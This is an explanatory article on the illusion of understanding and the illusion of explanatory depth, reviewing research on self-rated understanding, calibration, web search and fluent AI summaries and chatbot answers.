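# Illusions of understanding produced by fluent AI summaries and explanations

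## What it is to understand something, and to feel that one does

A person has an illusion of understanding when they feel they understand something better than they can show. Psychologists and philosophers of science have studied this illusion for decades in readers, students and scientists. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, have created a new setting in which to study it, because they write clear answers, summaries and explanations about almost anything on request.

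A reader asks an AI system how central banks set interest rates and reads a short, correct summary. A central bank has a target for inflation. When prices rise faster than the target, the bank raises its interest rate, loans become more expensive, households and firms spend less, and inflation slows. The reader follows every sentence and finishes feeling informed. Then a friend asks what would be different in a country where nearly every homeowner has a thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage, and the reader has no idea. Those homeowners' payments would stay the same, so one of the ways a higher rate reduces spending would work more slowly. The reader may remember the whole summary without understanding how its parts depend on one another.

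*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) treats understanding as an ability rather than an experience or a state of mind. It consists of knowing how things depend on one another, and a person shows it by using that knowledge to act successfully, as a mechanic does when repairing an engine, to predict how something will behave, or to explain it. For Ylikoski, explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if something had been different. On this account, a person understands something better the more failures she can repair and the more varied the what-if questions she can answer.

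A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone may operate a machine skilfully but be unable to explain how they do it, and nobody can intervene in a past event, however well they understand it. So no single test can show how much a person understands, and a quiz that asks only for the names and dates in a text measures almost none of it.

Knowing facts is a more modest achievement than understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who can see that it is raining but knows very little about why or when it will stop. Believing a true explanation on trust also falls short of understanding. The philosopher Alison Hills imagines someone who accepts, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy. This person believes a true explanation but has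 only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion, and could not draw further conclusions from that connection.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding simply by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, held that expressing understanding does not impart it in the way that expressing knowledge imparts knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample: I ask why you are late, you answer "traffic", and I understand at once. The answer works because I already know about roads and meetings. The view that telling can be enough seems more plausible for easy cases, and it allows that an AI summary can convey real understanding, especially to a reader who already has most of the surrounding ideas. A reader who lacks them may learn little more than the summary's wording.

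### The feeling and why it misleads

The feeling of understanding is the sense that one has grasped something. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their own understanding. According to Ylikoski, the feeling is useful as a signal to stop looking for more information. Understanding anything completely would take an enormous amount of time, so a rough signal that we know enough to carry on is better than none. But the feeling can come too early, as it does for the reader of the central-bank summary, who stops there because the question feels settled.

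Some philosophers draw a less firm line between the feeling and the ability. Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding is in some way transparent to the person who has it, and ties this transparency to the person's ability to state their reasons. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that understanding is no more transparent than knowledge is. The experimental evidence favours Grimm. The National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994) reviews work from the 1980s in which readers claimed to understand a text fully but had failed to notice that sentences in it contradicted each other.

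Trout (2002) argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, though it drives people's judgements of which explanations to accept. Galen presumably had the feeling when he wrongly attributed melancholy to black bile, and so did the alchemists. Ptolemy was confident that the earth had to lie at the centre of the universe. Darwin also found his explanation of the origin of species satisfying, and he was right. Because the feeling accompanies both true and false explanations, a person cannot use it alone to tell which kind she has.

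Trout traces the feeling of understanding in large part to two biases. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results were. When they asked the same people months later to recall their estimates, 84 percent misremembered them in a way that made the outcome look more foreseeable. The second is overconfidence. In a study by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, when people put the odds that an answer was correct at 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time.

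Ylikoski objects, however, that these experiments concern forecasts and factual questions rather than explanations, and adds that the idea of a general overconfidence bias has itself been challenged. Critics have argued that experimenters pick unusually tricky questions, and Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, recounts several studies in which overconfidence shrank or vanished when questions were drawn at random from a natural pool. Ylikoski therefore relies on a narrower finding by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, whose participants lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices after trying to explain them. This is stronger support than Trout's because it doesn't assume that people are overconfident about everything, although Trout's historical point doesn't depend on the biases.

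Expertise only partly protects people from illusions of understanding. In one study, students of physics and of music theory read texts from both fields. Those with more expertise in a field were more confident about its texts than their performance justified, and they seem to have based that confidence on their expertise rather than on the text itself. Ylikoski suggests, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that working scientists are prone to something similar, since they often have no expert answer to check their explanations against and must take much of their colleagues' competence on trust.

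One of his suggestions is closely relevant to summaries. Scientists often understand a phenomenon through a theory, and because the theory is hard to learn, a scientist may mistake understanding the theory for understanding the phenomenon. She shows that she understands the theory by drawing the right inferences from it, but to show that she understands the phenomenon, she has to predict it, intervene in it or answer questions about it. The central-bank reader could have made the same mistake with a summary, which is far easier to understand than a theory, by taking a real understanding of the text for an understanding of interest rates.

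People with low confidence may also understand more than they think, because people learn a good deal without noticing. In experiments that Trout describes, listeners recognised words faster and with fewer errors when the words were spoken by voices they had heard earlier, though they did not know that they had been learning anything about the voices.

### Measuring the gap

People thus have an illusion of understanding when they think they understand more than they can show. Detecting it requires measuring both, because a confident person may understand the material well, and a person who scores poorly may have expected to.

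The simplest comparison is calibration, which is how closely a person's overall estimate of her understanding or score matches the measured result. Koriat gives the usual calculation, which subtracts average accuracy from average confidence, with both on the same scale. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. If a person rates her understanding at 6 on a seven-point scale and then gets 60 percent of the questions right, the difference between the two numbers is meaningless. Such ratings can show whether confidence rose or fell, but not how far it exceeds performance.

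Suppose the reader will face ten what-if questions about central banks. If she studies without AI, she predicts 6 correct answers and gets 5. If she studies with an AI summary, she predicts 9 and gets 7. (The figures are invented.) With AI she learns more, getting two more questions right, but her overestimate also doubles from one question to two. The AI has both helped her learn and deepened her illusion of understanding. Someone who looked only at her scores, or only at the gap between her predictions and her scores, would miss one of these effects.

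Whether her score matters more than the gap between her predicted and actual scores depends on what she does next. If the task requires 6 correct answers, she is better off with the AI, even though she overestimates her score. If it requires 8, she may be better off without it. Without AI she would predict 6, see that she was not ready and keep studying, whereas with AI she would predict 9 and stop studying when she could only get 7. A person can therefore understand more and still be worse at judging where her understanding ends.

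Confidence and knowledge can also rise together, leaving the gap between them roughly unchanged. Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, had 452 people read either a short introduction to natural selection, adapted from a textbook, or an unrelated text about comets. Those who read about natural selection gained 11.9 points of confidence on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.1 for the others, and scored 12.0 out of 24 on a test of the topic, compared with 10.0. Their confidence exceeded their scores by 16.6 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the comet readers, and the analysis found no reliable difference between the groups. The natural selection readers stayed overconfident, but their added confidence was roughly in line with what they had learned. The estimate is imprecise enough that the gap could have widened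 by several points. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a clear introduction must make people more overconfident.

The same researchers show that the gap between confidence and score can narrow either because people know more or because they feel less confident, so it is hard to interpret without both figures. Some of their participants took the test before reading as well as after. These people ended up better calibrated than the rest because they scored higher, while their confidence was about the same. In a further experiment, 450 people took the first test and half of them learned their result. Among those who did, the overestimate fell from 15.3 points to 3.8 because they lowered their confidence. They learned no more than the people who had received no result.

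Calibration compares only totals, so it doesn't show whether a person knows which of her answers are right. Resolution is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Suppose another reader predicts that she will get seven out of ten answers right, and she does, so her calibration is perfect. She had marked seven answers as certain and three as guesses, but all three guesses were right and three of the certain answers were wrong. She knows how much she understands but is badly mistaken about which parts, so if she uses her confidence to decide what to study again, she will choose the wrong parts.

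Conversely, a person can be grossly overconfident and still perfectly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Koriat imagines someone who answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly but assigns a probability of .90 to every correct answer and .89 to every wrong one.

People's resolution is often poor when they judge their understanding of texts. The National Research Council reports that when Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein asked readers how confident they were that they could verify inferences from a text, the correlation between confidence and performance was typically near zero. (The council calls this correlation "calibration", which can confuse readers who compare older and newer work.) Methodological flaws made some of the earliest estimates too low, but the correlation stayed weak after researchers corrected the flaws.

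Confidence seems to track accuracy much better on general-knowledge questions, but Koriat found that this depends on which questions are asked. Across 16 experiments, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on questions that most people get right, but more confident in their wrong answers on questions that most people get wrong. A measure of resolution therefore describes a person together with a particular set of questions, and the same person could score differently on another set.

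### What the illusion is not

Being misinformed is a separate problem from having an illusion of understanding. A reader who believes a false account of interest rates but says she could not explain it is misinformed, but she does not overrate her understanding. The central-bank reader was not misinformed but did have the illusion. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave people overrating what they understand, so better fact-checking of AI systems would be welcome but would not remove the problem.

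The illusion also differs from overtrust, which is relying on a source more than its reliability warrants. A person can accept everything an AI system tells her while knowing that she could not defend any of it. She can also trust carelessly and still understand well. In a case from Duncan Pritchard, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person whose house has burned down happens to rely on the one source that gives the true cause, faulty wiring, while every other source offers a plausible falsehood. Pritchard holds that she was too lucky to know why the fire started, but that she can understand why it did.

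Finally, loss of skill is a change over time, so to establish it one has to show that a person could once do something and now cannot. The central-bank reader may never have been able to reason about interest rates, while an economist who has stopped building forecasts by hand may have lost the ability and know it. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others, though they can reinforce one another, since someone who believes she still understands a task has little reason to practise it.

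How people judge their own competence affects others too. The National Research Council observed that these judgments influence which tasks people volunteer for, whether they seek further instruction and how much confidence they inspire. If many people came to overestimate their understanding of the economy or government in the same way at the same time, they might not notice that they were losing the ability to steer either. This possibility is relevant to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces human participation in social institutions.

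## The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the Yale researchers Rozenblit and Keil published the experiments on which Ylikoski relied and named their finding the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate how well they can explain how something works, and typically discover this only when they try. Researchers have since compared how people rate their understanding before and after trying to explain political policies, historical events and, more recently, subjects they learned about from AI, so it matters a good deal what this comparison measures.

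### The procedure

A participant first learns to use a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means an expert's understanding. The experimenters show her examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding of devices such as a crossbow. She then rates how well she understands each of 48 items, including zippers and can openers.

Next she explains in writing how four of the items work, step by step, and each step has to lead to the next. For the zipper, she would need to say how the slider brings the two rows of teeth together and why they hold once it has passed. She then rates her understanding again.

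After rating her understanding of a device twice, the participant answers a diagnostic question, which she can get right only if she knows a critical part of the mechanism. She then rates herself a third time and reads a short expert account of the device. Finally, she rates how well she now thinks she understood the device before reading the account, and how well she understands it now. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the procedure with a hand-operated air pump and asked how pulling the handle made air enter the chamber.

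The size of the illusion is the drop from her first rating to a later one, usually the rating she gives straight after explaining or after the diagnostic question. She gives her last rating after reading a clear expert account, so it measures how well she feels she understands when she is in the same position as the central-bank reader. The procedure ends with that rating, and nobody checks whether she could now explain the zipper.

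*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.49, which other researchers calculated from two of the original experiments. Participants' ratings of their own understanding therefore fell by about half a standard deviation, or half the typical spread among the ratings, which is a moderate drop.

Rozenblit and Keil made the same comparison for knowledge of facts, such as the names of capital cities, procedures, such as baking a cake, and narratives, such as the plots of films. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives than for devices. If people overrated everything they knew, or always lowered their ratings the second time, their ratings for baking a cake should have fallen too. This comparison is the main reason to think that explanatory knowledge is especially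 prone to the illusion.

### Why explanations are easy to overrate

Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributed the illusion to several properties that explanatory understanding has and other kinds of knowledge lack.

One reason for the illusion is that people can know what a device does without knowing its mechanism. Someone who has used zippers all her life knows what they are for and how to use them. If she rates her understanding on that basis, she will be surprised by how little she can write about how the slider and teeth work. Everyday language makes this mistake easier to make. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. She wants to know what to press, not how short-range radio waves work.

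Confusing function with mechanism cannot explain the whole illusion, because people also overrate their understanding of tides and earthquakes, which have no function. Rozenblit and Keil found that self-ratings of understanding dropped somewhat more for devices than for natural phenomena, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They concluded that this confusion was a small factor in people's overconfidence about devices.

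Visible parts may also lead people to overestimate what they know. Someone looking at a can opener can work out a lot about how it works, and she may think she already knew what she is learning from the object. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of their parts in view. But Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so the ratings may have been higher because the devices really are easier to understand.

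An explanation also has no clear end point, which makes it hard for a person to check whether she can give all of it. A recipe ends when the cake is baked, and a story ends when the film does. But after explaining that the zipper's slider pushes the teeth together, she can still ask why teeth of that shape hold, and then why the metal doesn't bend. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because complete understanding of a phenomenon would require knowing every variable and condition in the causal system. A person with an incomplete explanation has an illusion of understanding only when she assumes, without checking, that she could also explain the levels beneath the one she knows.

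Finally, people rarely have to explain how things work. Most adults have retold films and followed recipes, and they noticed when they got stuck. Few have ever had to explain how a toilet works, so they have had no failed attempts from which to correct their estimates of their understanding. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with a result that Gaviria and Corredor describe, in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Students presumably have to explain the laws of thermodynamics more often than how WiFi works. Perhaps graduates remember that they could once explain topics from their field and have not noticed how much they have forgotten.

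Those graduates may instead have been rating what they thought they ought to know. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor had found that the illusion was larger for topics people thought it more socially desirable to understand. Their 2024 experiment tested whether this effect depended on careful thought. They asked 262 college students to rate how well they understood events in their country's history. Some did this under time pressure while holding dot patterns and syllables in memory, which should have left them less attention for checking what they knew.

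Neither the desirability of the topic nor the added mental load had a direct effect on the illusion, so the experiment did not reproduce the earlier result. In exploratory analyses, students who did worse on the memory tasks had a larger illusion, and those who reasoned more analytically had a smaller one. The researchers had not planned to test the link with memory, so it needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it. The link with analytical reasoning is better supported, because an earlier study of commercial products found the same pattern.

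### Bicycles, and children's explanations

Rozenblit and Keil mainly measured people's opinions of their own explanations. In 2006, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson published a test of how much people actually understood about bicycles, whose important parts are all in plain view. She gave people a sketch with pieces missing and asked them to draw in the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then tried to choose the correct arrangement from sets of four pictures, so that poor drawing could not account for their mistakes. They rated their knowledge of how bicycles work before and after, again from 1 to 7.

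Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair a bicycle. Some people ran the chain around both wheels, which would force it to stretch whenever the rider steered, and others joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible. Among 81 non-experts, 44 percent made at least one such error in the drawing and 40 percent made one in the picture test. Of the people in her studies who rarely or never cycled, nearly all had learned to ride and almost half owned a bicycle.

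Lawson then tested 94 more people and told them in advance to think about what the pedals and chain do. They did no better. Sixty percent made a drawing error, a rate she attributed largely to the group's higher proportion of women, who made more errors than men throughout. Only 9 percent of 68 cycling experts made an error, and 16 percent of 58 non-experts did when they could look at a real bicycle while drawing. People could easily work out the mechanism by looking at a bicycle but had not memorized it, much as the hypothesis about visible parts would suggest.

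The average self-rating barely fell, from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, and neither drop was statistically reliable. People who first rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors (correlations ranged from -.35 to -.43), so the ratings had some value. But a researcher who looked only at the drop in ratings would have concluded that these people had almost no illusion about bicycles, even though more than 40 percent of them could not show how one works.

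The illusion appears early in life. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, asked children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade to rate their understanding and then explain. The second and fourth graders clearly overestimated their understanding of devices, but not of procedures. They recognised the error after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil found the same contrast between devices and procedures in adults. Especially with young children, a rating can stay level after the explanation for two reasons. The child may have judged her understanding correctly from the start, or she may not have noticed that her explanation was poor.

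### Whether the drop is specific to what people explain

On the usual account, trying to explain how a zipper works exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of zippers. If so, it should not change how well she thinks she understands helicopters. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues tested this prediction in three preregistered experiments (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023). Online participants rated their understanding of six items, explained one of them and then rated all six again.

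In the first experiment, with 240 people and six mechanical devices, ratings of understanding fell both for the device people had explained and for the five they had not. The second experiment, with 327 people, added a control group who typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. The researchers also told everyone, before both ratings, that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next. The third, with 264 people, mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. The table gives the average ratings before and after.

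| Experiment in Meyers and colleagues | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | People who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: devices | 3.99 to 3.60 | 3.99 to 3.45 | no such group |
| 2: devices | 3.47 to 3.11 | 3.47 to 3.03 | 3.56 to 3.37 |
| 3: mixed topics | 4.07 to 3.86 | 4.01 to 3.59 | 4.10 to 3.95 |

People who had only copied out a paragraph about a bedroom also lowered their ratings of their own understanding. In the second experiment, their ratings fell about half as much as those of people who had explained something. Part of the apparent illusion in a simple before-and-after study would therefore come from asking the same question twice. People may think a little harder the second time, or decide that their first rating was too generous. In the third experiment, ratings for the explained item fell by 0.21 points, only slightly more than the 0.15-point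 drop among people who explained nothing.

Ratings of the unexplained items fell at least as far as ratings of the explained one. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a different item works better than explaining the item itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. They suggest that someone who fails to explain a zipper also comes to doubt her knowledge of other things, such as helicopters. On this reading, the illusion is real but broader than the usual account allows, and one failure could correct her overestimates of both.

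Another possibility is that explaining anything makes people more cautious in all their ratings, in which case a drop reveals little about any particular item. These experiments cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because they measured only ratings and never tested what people knew about the items they had not explained. Future experiments could also ask people to rate their knowledge of some capital cities and recipes. If people lowered their ratings for cooking pasta after failing to explain how a zipper works, general caution would look like the better explanation.

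There are also reasons to be cautious about these results. Earlier studies that included control groups usually found no drop in ratings in those groups. Meyers and colleagues, unlike the earlier researchers, asked people to rate every item again and left out the original training with worked examples. The groups also ended up uneven, with 119 people in the explanation group of the third experiment and 145 in the control group, which suggests that more people quit when they had to explain something. If the people who quit were less reflective, the effect of explaining would look larger than it is. The researchers reply that the effect was smaller in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater.

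### Whether both ratings concern the same thing

People also rate their understanding lower, without having to explain anything, when something draws their attention to how a device works. Zemla and Corral asked 329 undergraduates how well they understood the workings of 41 devices. Half saw ordinary photographs of the devices, and half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. Average ratings were 5.37 out of 7 with the ordinary photographs and 4.22 with the parts exposed. Exposing the parts lowered the average rating for every device except the spray bottle.

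In a second experiment, the researchers left out the photographs and asked true-or-false questions without telling people whether their answers were correct. People who had answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding of devices lower than those asked about functions.

The difference between the two sets of photographs was 1.15 points, more than twice the largest drop in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two scales had different labels, but changing the picture can evidently move ratings as much as attempting an explanation. The result also counts against a simple version of the visible-parts hypothesis, since people who saw more of the parts felt they understood less. Perhaps parts look familiar in their working positions but puzzling when spread out on a table.

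The photograph experiment did not test what the students knew, so it does not establish that those who saw whole devices had an illusion and the others had been cured of it. A student who gives herself a 6 for staplers because she can use and refill one may be right, and so may a student who gives herself a 4 because she can't say what the spring does.

Zemla and Corral note that the original procedure is less open to this objection because participants see a detailed mechanistic explanation before they rate anything. Someone who still answers based on function has misjudged her knowledge rather than misread an ambiguous question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had already tested whether such training is enough. They gave 83 undergraduates the original training examples, then asked some to rate their general understanding of each device, as Rozenblit and Keil had done, and others to rate how deeply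 they understood its physical and mechanical workings. Everyone then explained a zipper and an air pump.

When the first question specified mechanical workings, the drop shrank considerably for the zipper and disappeared for the air pump. The difference between the two sets of instructions was 0.60 standard deviations. The analysis behind this figure seems to count each student's two devices as independent observations, which overstates its precision, but the effect was also statistically significant for each device separately. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that the illusion occurs largely because people first rate their knowledge of what a device does and, after explaining it, rate their knowledge of how its parts produce that result.

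Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's account also makes the comparison with recipes and films harder to interpret. What a recipe does is less easily separated from how it works, so people have less opportunity to rate one at first and the other later. Rozenblit and Keil's contrast between devices and procedures could therefore arise because explanations are especially easy to overrate or because the question about devices is especially easy to misunderstand. Natural phenomena are harder to explain this way. An earthquake has no purpose that people could confuse with its mechanism, though they may still know what it looks like and what damage it does.

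The researchers acknowledge that two devices and 83 students are not enough to settle the matter, but the result suggests that part of the drop has little to do with people overrating their knowledge of mechanisms. How much this matters depends on what a person does with her first answer. If she feels that she understands a device because she can use it, and so doesn't look up how it works before trying to repair it, the confusion has misled her about something that matters, regardless of how the questionnaire produced it.

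### What a drop in ratings can establish

A drop in a person's ratings of her own understanding is good evidence that she has revised her opinion of it. If a control group rates itself twice without explaining anything, and its ratings fall less, the researcher can attribute the extra drop to the explaining. If both ratings are specifically about understanding the mechanism, the drop is less likely to come from people rating something different the second time.

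Even then, a drop does not measure understanding, because both ratings are people's own opinions. Lawson's cyclists and non-cyclists show that people can seriously lack understanding and still lower their ratings very little. Another part of the experiment by Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suggests that the reverse can also happen. Before explaining each device, some students had to compare it with similar things, such as buttons and Velcro for the zipper. The researchers expected this to produce deeper explanations and therefore higher ratings afterwards. Instead, these students' ratings fell further than those of students who had only described what the device looked like. The researchers suggest that the comparison may have made students realise how much there was to explain, and so judge even a better explanation more harshly. Nobody scored the explanations independently, so the experiment cannot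 show whether they were better.

For the same reason, we can't measure the error in the first rating by comparing it with the second. A person whose rating falls from 6 to 4 may still be overrating her understanding, or 5 may have been accurate and she lost confidence and rated herself too low.

When researchers compare two ways of learning, a larger drop in self-rated understanding does not necessarily mean a larger illusion. In a hypothetical study, one group reads an AI summary about central banks and another reads a textbook chapter. The summary readers rate their understanding at 6 and drop to 4 after trying to explain how interest rates affect inflation, while the textbook readers start at 5 and also drop to 4. The meaning of the larger drop depends on the quality of the explanations. If the summary readers' explanations were better, their first rating may have been closer to the truth,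 and the fall to 4 may have been an overreaction. If the explanations were equally good, the summary added a point of unearned confidence, which the attempt to explain removed. If the summary readers' explanations were worse, they were overrating themselves before the attempt and, relative to the textbook readers, still were afterwards.

The ratings are identical in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to either have the explanations scored by someone who does not know which group wrote them or measure calibration with a set of what-if questions.

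## Mistaking available knowledge for one's own

Most people can't explain how a zipper works, but this rarely causes them trouble because other people know how to make and repair zippers. Psychologists call this the division of cognitive labour, and a group whose members rely on one another's knowledge is a community of knowledge. One proposed cause of the illusion of understanding is that people in such a community lose track of where their own knowledge ends and other people's begins. If that is right, an AI system that can answer almost any question at any time could make this mistake more common.

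Relying on others is usually sensible, and scientists do it constantly. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) points out that most researchers who use brain scanners to study the mind have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become a result. A molecular biologist may have to trust experts on X-ray crystallography, bioinformatics and organic chemistry to finish one narrow project, and those experts trust others in turn. Keil thinks science succeeds partly because scientists know whom to trust and when. For example, neuroscientists ignore even sincere astrologers, and a cell biologist doesn't consult anyone about whether a cell is moving.

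Laypeople have some of this skill too. According to *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2008), adults have a strong sense of how knowledge clusters in the world, and they use it to find information and choose experts. But the skill helps only people who notice they are relying on someone else. A biologist who forgets that a result came from a crystallographer has no reason to ask whether the crystallographer was right.

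### Borrowing the scientists' understanding

Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, tested whether people confuse other people's knowledge with their own. Participants read short news items about natural phenomena the researchers had invented, such as glowing rocks and humming stalactites. Some items reported that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not yet understand it, but none explained it. Participants still rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon.

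The difference was small. *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (Brown University, 2016) reports that in one version, researchers told participants that a description is not an explanation. Participants still rated their own understanding at 2.10 on average when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.90 when scientists did not. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so participants did not think they understood glowing rocks well, but they thought they understood them a little better simply because scientists did.

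In another of the four experiments, the scientists had an explanation but kept it secret, and the effect disappeared. The effect apparently requires that the knowledge seem available. A further experiment tested another explanation, that people assume a phenomenon is easier to understand once they hear that scientists have understood it. Sloman and Rabb report that this inference did not account for the result.

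*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* (Fullerton, Sloman and Chan) found the same pattern in China. *You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) reproduced it with 291 people recruited online. Their average score for understanding was 3.11 on a five-point scale when scientists understood and 2.70 when scientists did not. The researchers reverse-scored one of each person's two sets of answers, so these figures are not plain averages of what people wrote. Whether the item cited an academic journal or a local newspaper made no difference.

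In the replication, participants felt that they had received more of an explanation when the scientists understood (3.21 against 2.54), although they had received none in either condition. Jones and Haga take this difference as evidence that people did not misread the items, since anyone who mistook a description for an explanation should have done so in both conditions. That inference seems too quick, because an item that begins by saying scientists have "thoroughly explained" a cave formation encourages the reader to take what follows as the explanation. Such a reader has misjudged the news item rather than confused the scientists' knowledge with her own. Sloman and Rabb's version with the warning addresses this worry better, because the difference persisted there.

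Jonathan Kominsky and Keil found that people make a related error about word meanings. Most English speakers know that a ferret is not a weasel, and many would expect to be able to explain the difference, but they rely on zoologists or dictionaries to keep the two apart. In experiments published in 2014, children and adults overestimated how much they knew about such differences, and young children did so more. Adults judged themselves accurately on another task about words, so general overconfidence is unlikely to explain the error.

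### Searching the web

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil applied the idea to the internet in nine experiments, published in 2015 as *Searching for Explanations*. In the basic design, one group searched the web for explanations of everyday things, such as why golf balls have dimples, and another group did not use the web. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about American food. Those who had searched the web rated themselves higher.

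*Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (PsyPost, 2015) describes an experiment that tested whether searchers rated themselves higher simply because they had read more. The comparison group read text from the same website that the searchers found, and the searchers still rated themselves higher. The difference also appeared when a search turned up nothing useful. It did not extend to every kind of question, which suggests that searching does not make people more confident about everything.

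Searching might also activate real knowledge. A person who reads about golf balls may remember some physics and be able to explain more than before. But it is hard to see how this would help with questions about American food, or how a fruitless search would help with anything. Fisher and his colleagues mainly collected ratings, which can show that searchers became more confident but not that their confidence was unwarranted. Eliseev (2022), in *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, examined both people's confidence in their explanations and the accuracy of those explanations, and concluded that searching did not benefit learning.

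A more serious alternative explanation is that the searchers were rating what they could find out. A writer for The Psychologist who had looked up the question about golf balls did not feel like an authority on American food, but did feel able to become knowledgeable about it with a click, as long as a phone was at hand. Fisher and his colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by making clear that they were asking what people knew without outside help. They also showed people pictures of brains with different amounts of activity and asked which would resemble their own while they answered the unrelated questions. The searchers chose more active brains, which they would have had no reason to do if they were thinking only of what they could look up.

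Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, ran four experiments and again found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability higher than people who only read them. Results in related research on the internet and memory are more mixed. A 2011 paper in *Science* reported that difficult questions made people think of computers, which slowed them down when they had to name the colour of computer-related words. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes a replication that did not conclusively confirm this effect. That doesn't affect the findings about self-ratings, but it is a reason not to treat all research on Google and the mind as equally secure.

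The cause of the rise in confidence is less certain than the rise itself. Eliseev found across nine experiments that searching raised people's confidence when the search felt easy and lowered it when the search felt difficult. People may therefore be treating ease as a sign of what they know, without confusing the web's knowledge with their own. The two accounts are compatible, since an answer found easily may also be easier to mistake for a memory. But they make different predictions about a slow, awkward search engine that holds just as much information. The simplest version of the boundary account predicts that confidence should still rise, because the information is still available.

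*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) offers the most direct evidence that people confuse what they know with what they can look up. In eight experiments, 1,917 participants typically answered general-knowledge questions either from memory or with Google. Those who used Google became more confident in their own memory as well as in their ability to find information. They also wrongly predicted that they would know more on a later test without the internet, which is hard to interpret as a claim about what they could look up. *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) describes a variant in which people had to write down their own answer before searching, and their confidence increased less.

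Ward also had people answer questions using either Google or Wikipedia, then showed them 70 questions, 50 familiar and 20 new. For each one, they had to say whether they had answered it from their own knowledge or from the internet. PsyPost reports that the Google users were less accurate and more often attributed to their own memory something they had found online. Both groups had used the internet, so access alone cannot explain the difference. Ward attributes it to how quick and smooth the search is. Google often provides an answer before people have finished trying to remember, so they never find out that they would have failed.

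Many of the other studies use a scale of "cognitive self-esteem", which combines people's ratings of how well they think, remember and locate information. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem*, found that the scores of 164 students rose when they had access to search tools. Part of this rise may be accurate, because students are better at locating information with a search engine than without one. A higher total is therefore evidence of an illusion only to the extent that it comes from the ratings of thinking and memory.

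### When the source is a chatbot

The pages in a list of search results have different authors and layouts, some contradict others, and the reader has to choose among them and put the pieces together. A chatbot gives one answer in one voice, addressed to the reader's question and often in the reader's own terms. The reader can then revise the question and get an answer that suits them even better. If speed and smoothness make people mistake the web's knowledge for their own, a chatbot should make the mistake easier. Adding references may not do much to remind readers that the knowledge came from separate sources. When about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

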